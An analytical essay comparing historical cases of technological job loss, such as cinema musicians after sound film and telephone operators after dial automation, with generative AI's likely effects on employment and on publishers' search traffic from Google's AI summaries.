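Job figures exist for eight of the twelve cases. Jobs fell in five of the eight and clearly rose only in film acting. They barely changed in Washington's projection booths, and for live musicians in the radio case they varied from place to place. This sample may overstate how often new media destroy jobs, because people are more likely to count workers in a trade that is visibly in trouble.

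### Whether the technology did the workers' task

New media can cost jobs even when no machine does the workers' task. French national newspapers cut staff after losing advertisers to television, and American papers that relied on classified notices did so after losing advertisers to Craigslist, although neither television commercials nor Craigslist produced any reporting.

The table better supports the reverse claim, that jobs disappear once a machine can do nearly all of the work. In the exceptions, such as the BBC's orchestras and Washington's cinema musicians before their contract changed, rules preserved the jobs. These losses were also faster. American cinemas cut half their musicians in two years, while Norwegian newspapers took ten years to lose about a fifth of their staff.

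Television reduced the number of jobs for entertainers by letting performers reach larger audiences, without doing the entertainers' task itself. Koenig found a net loss of about 13 per cent, which was much smaller and less certain than the loss among cinema musicians.

### Whether demand grew enough

Growing demand can offset a saving in labour only if demand grows enough. The 80 per cent rise in cinema attendance could protect a job if sound cut the labour needed per customer by no more than about 44 per cent, because 1.8 × 0.56 is about 1. In cinemas that showed only films, sound replaced nearly all of the musicians' labour, so these musicians are the clearest case in which growing demand did not protect workers.

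The same boom helped film actors, because sound films still needed casts and a larger market meant more parts. Demand growth therefore seems to protect jobs only when the technology leaves much of the work to people. The table has no case in which jobs grew while demand stayed flat.

### Whether the old medium found a new use that paid

After television arrived, radio moved to recorded music and local programmes, as Riepl expected of an old medium. But an hour of records needed far fewer people than an hour of network drama, so although radio is the best case for Riepl's law, it also shows that the law does not hold for jobs.

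American newspapers could have moved further into local news, which television covered badly, but they cut it because they could no longer afford as much of it. Norway's local papers did much better against the internet, and their readers had few other sources of detailed local news. Washington's large theatres kept most of their musicians to play for stage shows, but only until the shows ended.

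A new use therefore has to earn money and need the same kind of labour. The first requirement explains the newspaper cases well. Norwegian and French papers kept most of their audience but lost revenue and cut staff. American papers lost readers throughout the 1990s but kept their advertisers and cut only 6 per cent of their jobs.

Staffing also fell by a larger percentage than revenue in the two cases with the best data. Norwegian papers lost an estimated 17 per cent of their revenue and 23 per cent of their journalists' hours, and French papers lost about 11 per cent of their revenue and 21 per cent of their journalists.

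Revenue does not explain why cinema musicians lost jobs, since cinemas were gaining customers. Nor does it explain the losses among entertainers, whose work went to performers who reached larger audiences.

### Whether the new jobs suited the displaced workers

The best example of workers whose skills carried over is the boys who assisted silent-film projectionists and became full operators in the same booths. Cinema musicians had no similar way into the new jobs.

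Radio needed exactly the skills the musicians had, but it offered too little work. Film acting is another exception. Silent actors had much of the experience the new parts required, yet their careers were more likely to end than before.

Workers could lose their jobs even when the work continued. In its study of Washington, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) found that some theatres dismissed more musicians than necessary, then filled the vacancies with players other theatres had let go.

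### What eight cases can support

One rule fits all eight cases reasonably well. Jobs fell when the technology greatly reduced the labour needed to serve each customer or took away the money that paid for that labour. Jobs held up when the technology brought in customers and still needed the workers.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the cases cannot establish it. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so eight cases leave at least 24 combinations untested. The cases also overlap, since three come from the same cinemas in the same few years and three are newspapers. It is also easy to write a rule that fits known results, so a better test is to apply the rule to a case that wasn't used to write it.

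### Telephone operators

Telephone operation was a communications job that American companies automated city by city. An operator at the exchange connected each call by plugging a cord into a switchboard. Each new subscriber could be connected to every existing one, so the work became more complicated as the network grew. In 1919 AT&T, which ran most of the network, began installing dial telephones. Turning the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to the right line. A town's change to dial, known as a cutover, took two or three years to prepare and a few minutes to carry out.

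Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date the change to dial telephone service. They concentrated on 2,845 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 changed to dial before 1940. Larger places generally changed first, but similar places could change years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed in 1924, and Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, changed in 1939.

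This rollout study is less exposed than most to forbidden comparisons, which use places that already have a technology as the control group for places that get it later, because more than nine in ten of the towns did not get dial during the period. Three newer estimation methods gave results consistent with those from the older kind of regression.

After a town's telephone service cut over to dial, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent, as the rule predicts. Dial removed most of the labour in a local call, and it did not encourage people to make more calls by making them cheaper. Telephone companies typically raised their rates at the cutover, citing the cost of the equipment.

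National totals hide most of this loss.

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73,000 | 134,600 | 182,000 | 152,700 |
| Operators at other employers' switchboards | 2,400 | 5,700 | 22,800 | 41,200 |
| Young, white, American-born women as a share of telephone-industry operators | 72% | 69% | 59% | 28% |

The total number of operators fell by only 5 per cent from 1930 to 1940, which is inconclusive under the 10 per cent threshold. But the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators in the telephone industry fell by about 60 per cent. Telephone companies still needed experienced staff for long-distance calls and enquiries, and offices and hotels hired operators for their own switchboards. By about 2019, only some 5,000 operators remained in the United States.

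#### The women who already had the job

Researchers have found it hard to follow women from one census to the next because most changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees built by users of the genealogy site FamilySearch. In a 2021 draft, *Automation and the Future of Young Workers*, they reported following 16,253 telephone operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940.

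They compared these operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhoods, and measured whether the gap between the two groups was different in places that had changed to dial. The table gives the estimated effect of the change to dial on the operators, measured ten years after the census that recorded them in that job. Where the two versions of the calculation differ, it gives a range.

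| Outcome ten years later | All operators | Operators over 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −8 to −9 points | −12 to −14 points |
| Working at all | −4 points | −7 to −8 points |
| In the same occupation and industry, if working | −11 points | −9 to −13 points |
| Typical pay of her occupation, if working | −6% | −3% to −4% |
| In a lower-paid group of occupations than before, if working | +10 points | +6 to +9 points |

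The effects on employment were largest for women over 25, who would have been the most likely to stay in the job if dial service had not been introduced. The estimates of their later pay are less precise, and they are based on what women in each occupation typically earned in 1940, so they miss any pay cut within an occupation.

These effects would probably be larger in a more stable occupation, because many operators would have left the job even without dial. As many as 40 per cent left each year, according to AT&T's internal records, and only about two in five women in the sample were still working ten years later. Operators who held the job at the time of a cutover to dial were also more likely to move to another city afterwards.

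Feigenbaum and Gross summarise a survey by the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor, which covered 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year after they lost their jobs, the telephone company had taken back 18 of them and 33 worked elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in offices and seven at private switchboards. About two-thirds therefore had jobs, although many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before. The government also traced 73 dismissed cinema musicians in Washington and found that a similar share, 51, had some work a year later. Both groups were small and were looking for work in hard times.

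#### The women who came later

Young women who reached working age after a cutover to dial seem to have done better. In a typical town, dial removed operator jobs equal in number to 0.66 per cent of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, but the group's overall employment rate barely changed, rising by 0.03 percentage points.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. The best estimate is that other work fully made up for the loss, but a fall of 0.66 points, which would mean that none of the lost jobs had been replaced, is just inside that range.

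Evidence on where young women worked makes the optimistic reading more likely. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Some other shares had to rise when the operators' share fell, but if the women had spread across other occupations in proportion to each occupation's size, secretarial work would have gained only about 0.2 points and restaurant work less than 0.1. In the working-paper version, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) also counted help-wanted advertisements, and found about 20 per cent more for typists and waitresses after a cutover but no change for secretaries or stenographers.

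Much of the secretarial growth came in local industries that had not employed such workers before, which Feigenbaum and Gross regard as a form of new tasks. For example, a doctor who had once lost potential staff to the telephone company might now hire a stenographer to take patient notes. They found no sign that young women's wages fell or that young women displaced other workers, but their wage data could not detect changes of less than about 10 per cent. The new jobs were slightly worse on average, as the typical pay of young women's occupations fell by about 1 per cent, and by 2 per cent for those aged 16 to 20, who more often went into restaurant work.

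The difference between the two groups is plausible because a woman of 17 could learn to type instead of learning the switchboard, and local newspapers had often reported the change in advance. A woman of 35 had years of experience that few other employers wanted.

Later cohorts also had advantages that workers in other cases may lack. Demand for office workers was rising across the country, and white women could get jobs that employers denied to others. The switch to dial telephones eliminated only one kind of work, about 2 per cent of young women's jobs in each town, and did not affect typing or waitressing. But young women's employment fell after the switch in the cities where the Depression was most severe.

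## Whether AI meets the same conditions

Generative AI can do part of the work of typists, call-centre staff, translators and accountants at the same time, whereas dial telephones automated one kind of work. Because AI does workers' tasks, its closest precedents are sound film and the dial telephone, not the media that competed for audiences and advertisers.

Cinema musicians and local operators had little else to do once a machine did their main task. Most office jobs are more varied, so AI's effect on them depends a great deal on the tasks it can't do.

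### How much of the work AI can do

AI systems can now use ordinary office software. OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of completing tasks by operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

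Progress is also fast on broader measures. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index of capability. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out. The rate for models without that step is 6 points a year.

Test scores still overstate how well AI does a whole job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on the index. One research group's work is a narrow sample, and the result may not hold for long at the current rate of progress. But these tasks test more directly than the index whether AI can replace a worker.

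AI can already replace much of the effort in short, self-contained tasks. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides by the MIT economist David Autor (2026), describes an experiment that Noy and Zhang published in 2023. They asked 453 college-educated professionals to write documents typical of their occupations. People with access to ChatGPT took 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the others, and graders gave their work higher marks. A third of those with access said they had submitted ChatGPT's first draft unedited, and those who did edit it spent about three minutes doing so.

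The tasks in that experiment required no knowledge of a particular firm. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their jobs, mostly because it had too little information about their customers or products. This is less of a problem for models that can work in a firm's customer records, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Autor also distinguishes technology that removes the need for expertise in a job from technology that removes the supporting tasks. Taxi drivers no longer need to know a city by heart, so many more people can do the work and knowing the city no longer earns them extra. Accounting software did the arithmetic, while accountants still made the judgements. An estimate of how much of a job AI can do doesn't show which will happen, because a tool could take over the same number of hours either way.

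### The parts that are left

Old media survived newcomers by moving to other uses. An occupation can similarly survive automation if its workers spend more time on the remaining tasks. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, the research that Kellogg Insight described, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on nearly two centuries of American inventions.

The researchers needed to know which inventions could do which workers' tasks, but the first official American dictionary of occupations dates only from 1939. They therefore had a language model with web search list the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, about 14 per occupation. Another model summarised the patents. The researchers turned each task and summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to another when the two texts have similar meanings. A task counts as exposed to a patent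 if their embeddings are closer than 95 per cent of comparable pairs. This method links patents for automatic telephone exchanges to telephone operators, and a refrigerator patent to ice dealers.

Each occupation then gets an average exposure across its tasks and a concentration score, which is higher when the exposure falls on only a few tasks. The table shows how employment changed after each measure rose by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average.

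| Measure | Change in employment over the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Average exposure of the occupation's tasks | −11 to −13 points |
| Concentration of exposure in a few tasks, at the same average | +6 to +7 points |
| Growth of innovation in the occupation's industry (after 1910 only) | +8 to +10 points |

Inventors may aim at occupations whose workers are scarce, which would distort these results. Liu and colleagues therefore predicted each field's patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields, such as the advances in data storage that led to better computers, and the first two estimates barely changed. Although exposure has a clear average effect, it explains only a few per cent of the differences in job growth between occupations, so it is a poor predictor of any single occupation's future.

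The gain from concentration would be reassuring about AI if it meant that workers had moved to other tasks. Christina Patterson, an economist who commented on the paper, isn't sure that it does. She asked a language model to list the tasks of a telephone operator in the 1920s and got twelve, including plugging in cords and watching lights. Most were parts of a single task, connecting calls, which made up about 80 per cent of the job by the model's estimate. Counting them separately makes it look as if dial telephones affected many different tasks, when they eliminated the main one. Occupations with concentrated exposure may therefore have kept their jobs because inventions missed their core task.

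The cinema evidence fits Patterson's explanation better, because the musicians who kept their jobs were mostly those who already played for stage shows.

Another commentator, William Kerr, points out that estimates of how many of a worker's tasks AI can do miss much of the job loss caused by competing products. Solar panels and batteries can put coal miners out of work without doing anything like mining, and Craigslist did the same to newspaper editors.

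### Whether AI will favour less educated workers

Technology has favoured educated workers for over a century. From 1910 to 2020, employment in the most educated fifth of American occupations grew about 3.1 percentage points a year faster than in the least educated fifth, and Liu and colleagues attribute 1.1 points of that gap to technology. Inventions that matched manual tasks were followed by job losses throughout the period. Those that matched cognitive tasks were followed by job growth between 1910 and 1970, but by job losses between 1960 and 2020, when computers were taking over some office work.

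To forecast the next decade, the researchers assume that AI can do every cognitive task that takes less than a year to learn, and that it has half as much effect on tasks that take one to five years. Under these assumptions, about a third of all tasks are exposed to AI.

The historical results also imply that if the machine for a task becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, firms use about 4.6 per cent more of it relative to labour. But a 1 per cent fall in the cost of an occupation's output raises demand for that output by only about 1.3 per cent. An occupation in which AI affects every task equally therefore loses jobs.

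The table shows the forecast change in demand for labour, in per cent a year. The last column uses a published measure by Eloundou and others of which tasks AI can do, instead of the researchers' own assumption. Manual jobs here are those in production, transport and construction.

| Comparison | Main forecast | With the published measure |
|---|---|---|
| Most educated fifth of occupations, relative to the least educated | −0.65 | −1.21 |
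| Managers, relative to manual jobs | −0.59 | −1.05 |
| Sales and professional jobs, relative to manual jobs | −0.29 | −0.82 |
| Clerical and technical jobs, relative to manual jobs | −0.85 | −1.12 |
| Occupations with the most women, relative to those with the fewest | −0.53 | −0.56 |

In the main forecast, employment in the most educated occupations would fall by about 6 per cent over ten years relative to the least educated. With the published measure, it would fall by more than 11 per cent. These changes are moderate, and because the method only compares occupations with one another, it cannot show whether total employment would rise or fall. The reversal follows largely from the assumption that AI does cognitive tasks, which educated people do more of, so the calculation is more informative about the size of the shift than about its direction.

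Kerr agrees with the direction if AI stays limited to cognitive work. But companies are investing heavily in combining AI with robots. He says he can't tell which occupations will be hit hardest once AI can drive vehicles and prepare food.

The forecast also depends on whether AI works alone or assists people. In a 2026 Argentine experiment that Autor describes, 1,174 adults solved a business problem. The more educated outperformed the less educated by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with an AI assistant. This supports the forecast, since an assistant that narrows the gap makes education less valuable.

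In a model by Ide and Talamàs (2025), AI that only gives advice mostly helps the least knowledgeable people. AI agents that can also do the work compete with them, while the most knowledgeable people gain by supervising many agents at once. Autor calls the model elegant but extremely simplified. It is still a reason for caution, because the newest systems increasingly act as workers, while most experiments have tested assistants.

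### Falling costs and demand

Liu and colleagues assume that the price of AI will fall by 14 per cent a year, or 4.5-fold over ten years, as the cost of computers did from 1984 to 2015. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate a 4.5-fold fall takes seven months. For example, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and within 18 months it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower rate, five- to tenfold a year, but even then a 4.5-fold fall would take less than a year.

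These are the costs of answering test questions. A firm also has to pay people to set the system up and check its output, and their wages aren't falling 13-fold a year.

Lower prices protect jobs when they lead buyers to buy much more, as cheaper cotton cloth once did. But each further fall in the price of AI lowers the price of a finished product by less. Suppose a market report takes $100 of an analyst's time and $10 of AI. If the AI becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls by 8 per cent, from $110 to $101. The next tenfold fall saves less than 1 per cent. After that, the report gets much cheaper only if AI takes over more of the analyst's work, which puts the analyst's job at risk. So falling AI costs mainly make AI worth using for more tasks.

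Demand can also grow because a whole industry is improving. Occupations in industries with fast-growing innovation added jobs, as the table of historical results shows, but Patterson doubts that displaced workers shared in these gains. Equipment that carried calls over longer distances raised demand for telephone service in the 1920s, but it did little for the local operators whom dial service had replaced.

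### New tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain why work has survived so much automation. In their model, producing anything takes many tasks, and either people or machines do each one. Suppose people do 60 of 100 equally valuable tasks and so earn 60 per cent of all income. If machines take over ten of those tasks, people's share falls to 50 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this fall the displacement effect.

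Two other effects can make up for this loss. If automation raises total output by 20 per cent, people earn half of a larger total, which is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 of the original output, the same as before. People can also take on new tasks. If ten new tasks replace ten that machines already did, people are back to 60 tasks out of 100. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

"Automation and New Tasks" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses changes in labour's share of income in each industry to estimate how much automation reduced the demand for labour in the United States and how much new tasks raised it. From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced demand by about 0.5 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by about as much. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.7 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 per cent. New tasks were therefore already adding less demand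 than automation removed before generative AI appeared. The estimates are indirect because the method infers new tasks from income data.

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) looks for new work directly, using the US Census Bureau's index of job titles that people report. A title that first appears in a later edition is a sign of new work. New titles appeared faster in occupations where inventions had improved the output, and employment fell in occupations where inventions had automated tasks. The losses from automation have grown since 1980, but the gains from inventions that improve output have not.

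Each earlier machine could do only a few things, so most new tasks went to people. A sound projector, for example, could not learn to take dictation. AI learns from examples, and once one copy of a model can do a task, so can every other copy, while people have to learn it one at a time. If it takes two years to train people for a new occupation and AI learns the work in one, the occupation may never employ many people. This is the most important way AI could break with the past, and the historical record cannot settle whether it will, because no earlier technology could learn this way.

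The best reason for doubt is that people are bad at predicting new work. Kerr says few people in the mid-2000s would have guessed that the smartphone's largest effect on work would be ride-hailing. He would have bet on websites that let firms hire office workers anywhere in the world, but in November 2025 Uber was worth $208 billion and Upwork, the best-known of those sites, was worth $2.1 billion. Ride-hailing did employ many people, but they were needed to drive, which software could not do then and driverless cars are now starting to do.

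### Bottlenecks and feedback loops

Autor's lectures contrast two views among economists about how far automation can go. On the bottleneck view, production will keep needing some tasks that only people can do, so their labour stays valuable however much AI produces. On the feedback view, AI also automates research, including research on AI itself, and each improvement speeds up the next.

The bottleneck view can be written as

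output = compute^(1 − α) × labour^α

where compute is the amount of computing power and α is the share of tasks that only people can do. If AI can do everything, the equation becomes

output = A × (compute + κ × labour)

where A is what a unit of compute produces and κ is the compute needed to do one worker's job. Restrepo draws out the consequences in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). The table takes α as one half, sets A, κ and labour to 1, and assumes that pay equals what the last worker adds to output.

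| Compute | Output if people do essential tasks | Pay | Output if AI can do everything | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 17 | 1 |
| 64 | 8 | 4 | 65 | 1 |

When people do essential tasks, their pay grows as fast as output and they always receive half of output. When AI can do everything, their pay stays at 1 while their share of output falls from 20 per cent to less than 2. Autor asks what would happen if everyone stopped working. In the first case output would stop, and in the second hardly anyone would notice. People in the second case could still find jobs, but at a wage no higher than the cost of the compute that could replace them. A cinema pianist in 1931 was already in this position, since an owner who hired one would gain only what the soundtrack already provided.

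Jones and Tonetti (2025) calculate how much bottlenecks could hold back the economy. If AI did a set of tasks without limit, output would be multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is those tasks' share of costs and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. With σ at one half, unlimited software would raise output by only about 2 per cent, because everything else would still limit production. If AI did a third of all work by cost, output would rise by 50 per cent. As long as some tasks permanently need people, growth in their model eventually slows to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people's own abilities improve, and nearly all income goes to labour.

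Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) model the feedback loops by adding up the shares of tasks AI has automated in ordinary production and in several kinds of research, giving more weight to research in which new discoveries remain easier to make. In their model, growth accelerates without limit if the total exceeds 1. Computer hardware has a weight of 5, so automating just over a fifth of hardware research would be enough on its own.

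These results conflict mainly because they use different values of σ. Davidson and colleagues set it to 1, which, as Autor notes, rules out bottlenecks by assumption. Liu and colleagues use 0.5 for the tasks within a job, which favours the bottleneck view. They base that value on earlier studies, but those studies covered machines that could not do the remaining tasks at any price.

Kerr gives a reason bottlenecks may not last. When a warehouse has automated every step but one, its owner has an unusually strong incentive to automate the last, because the building would then no longer have to suit people at all. He visited a heavily automated warehouse that stored most of its goods on deep shelves that workers couldn't easily reach.

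Even a lasting bottleneck might not raise pay. Autor asks whether workers in bottleneck tasks become scarcer. They may not if displaced people can easily do the same work. Projectionists were essential to sound film, but they also had a union that controlled who could work in the booth.

### Where displaced workers could go

AI affects much of office work at once, so many of the people it displaces would have to move to a very different kind of job.

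In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) examined why workers are sometimes slow to move into the occupations that a new technology favours. They compared the wave of American innovation in electricity and assembly lines in manufacturing after 1900 with the wave in computers and communications after 1980. For each wave, they identified the favoured occupations and followed men's employment in them for about forty years.

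After 1900, men moved into the favoured occupations within two decades. After 1980, pay in the favoured occupations rose quickly, but employment did not grow faster than in other occupations until after 2000, and the total shift over forty years was about half as large as the earlier one. Employers wanted more of these workers long before they could get them. A slow spread of computers can't explain the delay, since pay would then have risen slowly too.

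The age of the workers who moved explains much of the difference. In the manufacturing wave, men aged 30 to 64 moved almost as much as younger men, but in the computer wave older men barely moved, and nearly all the growth came from men under 30. *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, an earlier version of the research, found that training also responded strongly among the young and weakly among older workers.

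Adão and colleagues attribute this to how much the skills differed. They scored each occupation on how much manual, routine and cognitive work it involved, and found that the occupations that benefited from computers were unusually different from the rest of the economy, unlike those that benefited from manufacturing. The comparison is rough because they had no comprehensive task data for 1900 and used scores from the late twentieth century for both waves.

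AI could create the same problem in the opposite direction. If Liu and colleagues are right, demand will shift from offices towards construction, transport and production, which are as different from office work as programming was from factory work. Adão and colleagues' results then imply that young people would adjust by training for different jobs, while office workers in their forties and fifties would mostly stay in office work or stop working.

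Liu and colleagues also found that older workers lost the most in the long run. When an occupation's average exposure was one standard deviation higher, employment over the next ten years fell by 11 to 12 points among people aged 46 to 65 at the start, but by only 2 to 5 points among those aged 16 to 25. Employers therefore did more than stop recruiting. Dial telephones had affected older operators in much the same way.

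A slow decline seems to do much less damage. Kerr cites a study of Swedish workers whose occupations shrank by at least a quarter between 1986 and 2013. Over those years, they spent about 2 per cent less time in work and earned about 5 per cent less than similar workers in other occupations. The lowest paid in each occupation earned about 10 per cent less. Washington's cinema musicians fared much worse, losing most of their jobs in a single month. But the Swedish workers had nearly three decades to adjust, and other kinds of work were growing.

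### Adoption and the preference for human work

How quickly AI displaces people also depends on how soon firms reorganise around it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that generative AI has reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet. Firms usually take longer than individuals to adopt a technology. Agrawal, Kim and Tambe (2026) note in *From Mainframes to Machine Learning* that digital technologies spread slowly and unevenly between companies. They argue that the gap between what firms need and what workers can do changes as a technology spreads, whereas much research attributes the slow spread to a fixed shortage of skilled workers.

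Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect the next few years to look like earlier transitions. Cinemas switched to sound in about three years because the equipment replaced one part of the show and left the rest of the business unchanged. But an insurer that wants AI to settle claims may have to change its records, its rules and who is responsible for mistakes. Models that can operate a firm's existing software should speed up adoption because the firm has less to rebuild.

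Some customers may also prefer work by people. They can act on that preference only if they can tell who did the work, and this is becoming harder. In a test that Epoch AI published in December 2026, American adults identified images as AI-made about 71 per cent of the time when the images came from early versions of the image generator Midjourney, but only 54 per cent when they came from models released since 2025, which is close to guessing. Labels could help, though cinema audiences still bought tickets when they knew the music was recorded.

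Personal contact may offer better protection. Liu and colleagues found no reliable link between inventions that matched interpersonal tasks, such as caring for or persuading people, and later job losses. The evidence is thin because such inventions were rare, and none of them could hold a conversation as AI can. But a patient who wants a nurse in the room can tell whether one is there, while a reader often can't tell whether a person wrote an article.

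## AI's effects so far on writers, translators and publishers

AI competes with publishers by answering readers' questions directly, and it can do part of the work of making an article.

### AI answers and visits to websites

In May 2024 Google began showing all its American users AI Overviews, summaries that a model writes from several websites. Publishers argue that the summaries are a substitute for visiting those sites. Google argues that they are a complement, because people search more and find sites they would have missed.

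Google's case has some support from its older service, Google News, which lists headlines with links to the articles. When Google News dropped Associated Press stories, other publishers lost visits, and when it closed in Spain, Spanish publishers did too. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) cite both cases but doubt that they apply to AI summaries, because a headline sends readers on to the article, while a summary can answer their question by itself.

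The best-known measurement of how often people click on links when Google shows an AI summary is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later described its design in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. Pew recorded the browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025, including 68,879 different searches. In April the researchers reloaded the results pages and found an AI summary on about 18 per cent of them. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one.

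Summaries appear more often for long queries and questions, which people may be able to answer without visiting a site even when there is no summary. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for the wording of the query and each person's habits, but they made no claim about cause. A Google spokesperson told MediaPost that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed query-set".

An experiment in early 2026 avoided this problem. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For some of them, chosen at random, the extension removed the summaries and moved the links up to fill the space. More than 95 per cent of participants noticed no change or were unsure. The table gives averages from 70,132 searches by the 770 people who either saw Google as usual or had the summaries hidden.

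| Average per search | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites, if Google had a summary to show | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click, if Google had a summary to show | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to other websites, if Google had no summary to show | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The last row is a placebo test, and its small difference could easily be chance. When Google had a summary available, showing it cut clicks to other sites by 38 per cent (39.8 per cent in a later version of the paper). Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page. Google had a summary for about 42 per cent of searches, so showing summaries cut clicks by roughly 15 per cent on average across all searches.

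Reid (2025), Google's head of search, defended AI search in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*. She wrote that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" and that slightly more of them were "quality clicks", after which people do not quickly return to Google. She published no figures. According to the trade site PPC Land, she later argued that the lost clicks were shallow. In the experiment, however, clicks lasted as long when summaries were hidden as when they were shown, and led back to Google no more often. People did not search more or report being more satisfied when they saw summaries.

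This is strong evidence for the people and period it covers. The participants regularly used Chrome on desktop computers, so the effect on phones may differ, and two weeks is too short to show whether summaries gradually change how often people search. Google's total could also hold steady if some sites gain visits while many others lose them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research in which Reddit, a discussion site that the summaries often quote, gained comments and commenters.

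One study measures how many search visits Wikipedia lost to Google's AI summaries. It compares about half a million English articles with their German and French versions, because Google did not yet show summaries by default in Germany or France. After May 2024, average monthly visits from search engines to an English article fell from 4,222 to 3,559, or 15.7 per cent. Visits to its German counterpart fell from 624 to 557, or 10.8 per cent. English articles therefore lost roughly 5.5 per cent of their search visits relative to German ones (0.843 ÷ 0.892 ≈ 0.945). The loss relative to French articles was 4.8 per cent.

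About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States. If they accounted for the whole loss, their visits fell by 12 to 14 per cent, close to the experiment's average. The estimate would be too high if English speakers were also turning to chatbots faster than Germans. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the way the study counts visits.

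Some publishers report much larger losses. Ziff Davis, which owns several technology sites, says that visits from Google's unpaid results fell by about 37 per cent (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Tobitt (2026) reports in *Fresh redundancies at Future as tech brands hurt by AI Overviews* that the British audience of the technology site Tom's Guide is 55 per cent smaller than it was before AI Overviews. Health charities have lost visitors too, according to McPhee (2026) in *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers*.

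These before-and-after figures also include the effects of changes to Google's rankings, competition from chatbots and any loss of interest in the sites. If a summary cuts clicks by about 40 per cent, summaries could explain the whole loss at Ziff Davis only if they now appeared on nearly every search that used to lead to its sites. They could explain all the loss at Tom's Guide only if they cut clicks there by more than in the experiment. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) quotes a mid-2025 survey of premium publishers that found a median fall of 10 per cent in visits from Google.

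*Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) reports a forecast by a British trade body that represents publishers. Based on a study of eight large publishers, it projects that their search traffic will halve by the third quarter of 2027. The forecast is more plausible if Google moves people to AI Mode, its conversational version of search. Agarwal and Sen also switched 295 people to AI Mode, and those who kept using it clicked on other websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 in the group that saw Google as usual. So many people dropped out that this comparison is only suggestive.

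### From lost visits to lost revenue

None of these studies of search measured revenue or employment. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* argues that lost traffic directly reduces revenue because most digital publishers depend on advertising, but it does not test this. The closest measurement is from Index Exchange, an advertising marketplace. In 2025, 69 per cent of the publishers on its platform had fewer chances to show an advertisement, with an average fall of 14 per cent, according to PPC Land. Higher advertisement prices could have offset some of the lost income, and Index Exchange did not isolate the effect of AI.

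The size of the loss also depends on how much a publisher relies on Google. A site that gets 40 per cent of its visits from Google loses 6 per cent of all its visits if those from Google fall by 15 per cent, and about 15 per cent if they fall by 37 per cent. Norwegian and French newspapers cut the number of journalists they employed by a larger percentage than their revenue fell, so even the smaller loss could affect jobs.

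Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75 per cent of the top publishers had asked AI companies not to use crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, on their sites. By comparing publishers that blocked crawlers early with those that blocked them later or never, they estimated that large publishers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly visits in the six weeks after blocking. The estimate for human visitors alone was similar but less certain. Zhao and Berman think the main reason is that chatbots stopped mentioning the publishers, which would lead fewer people to visit them directly.

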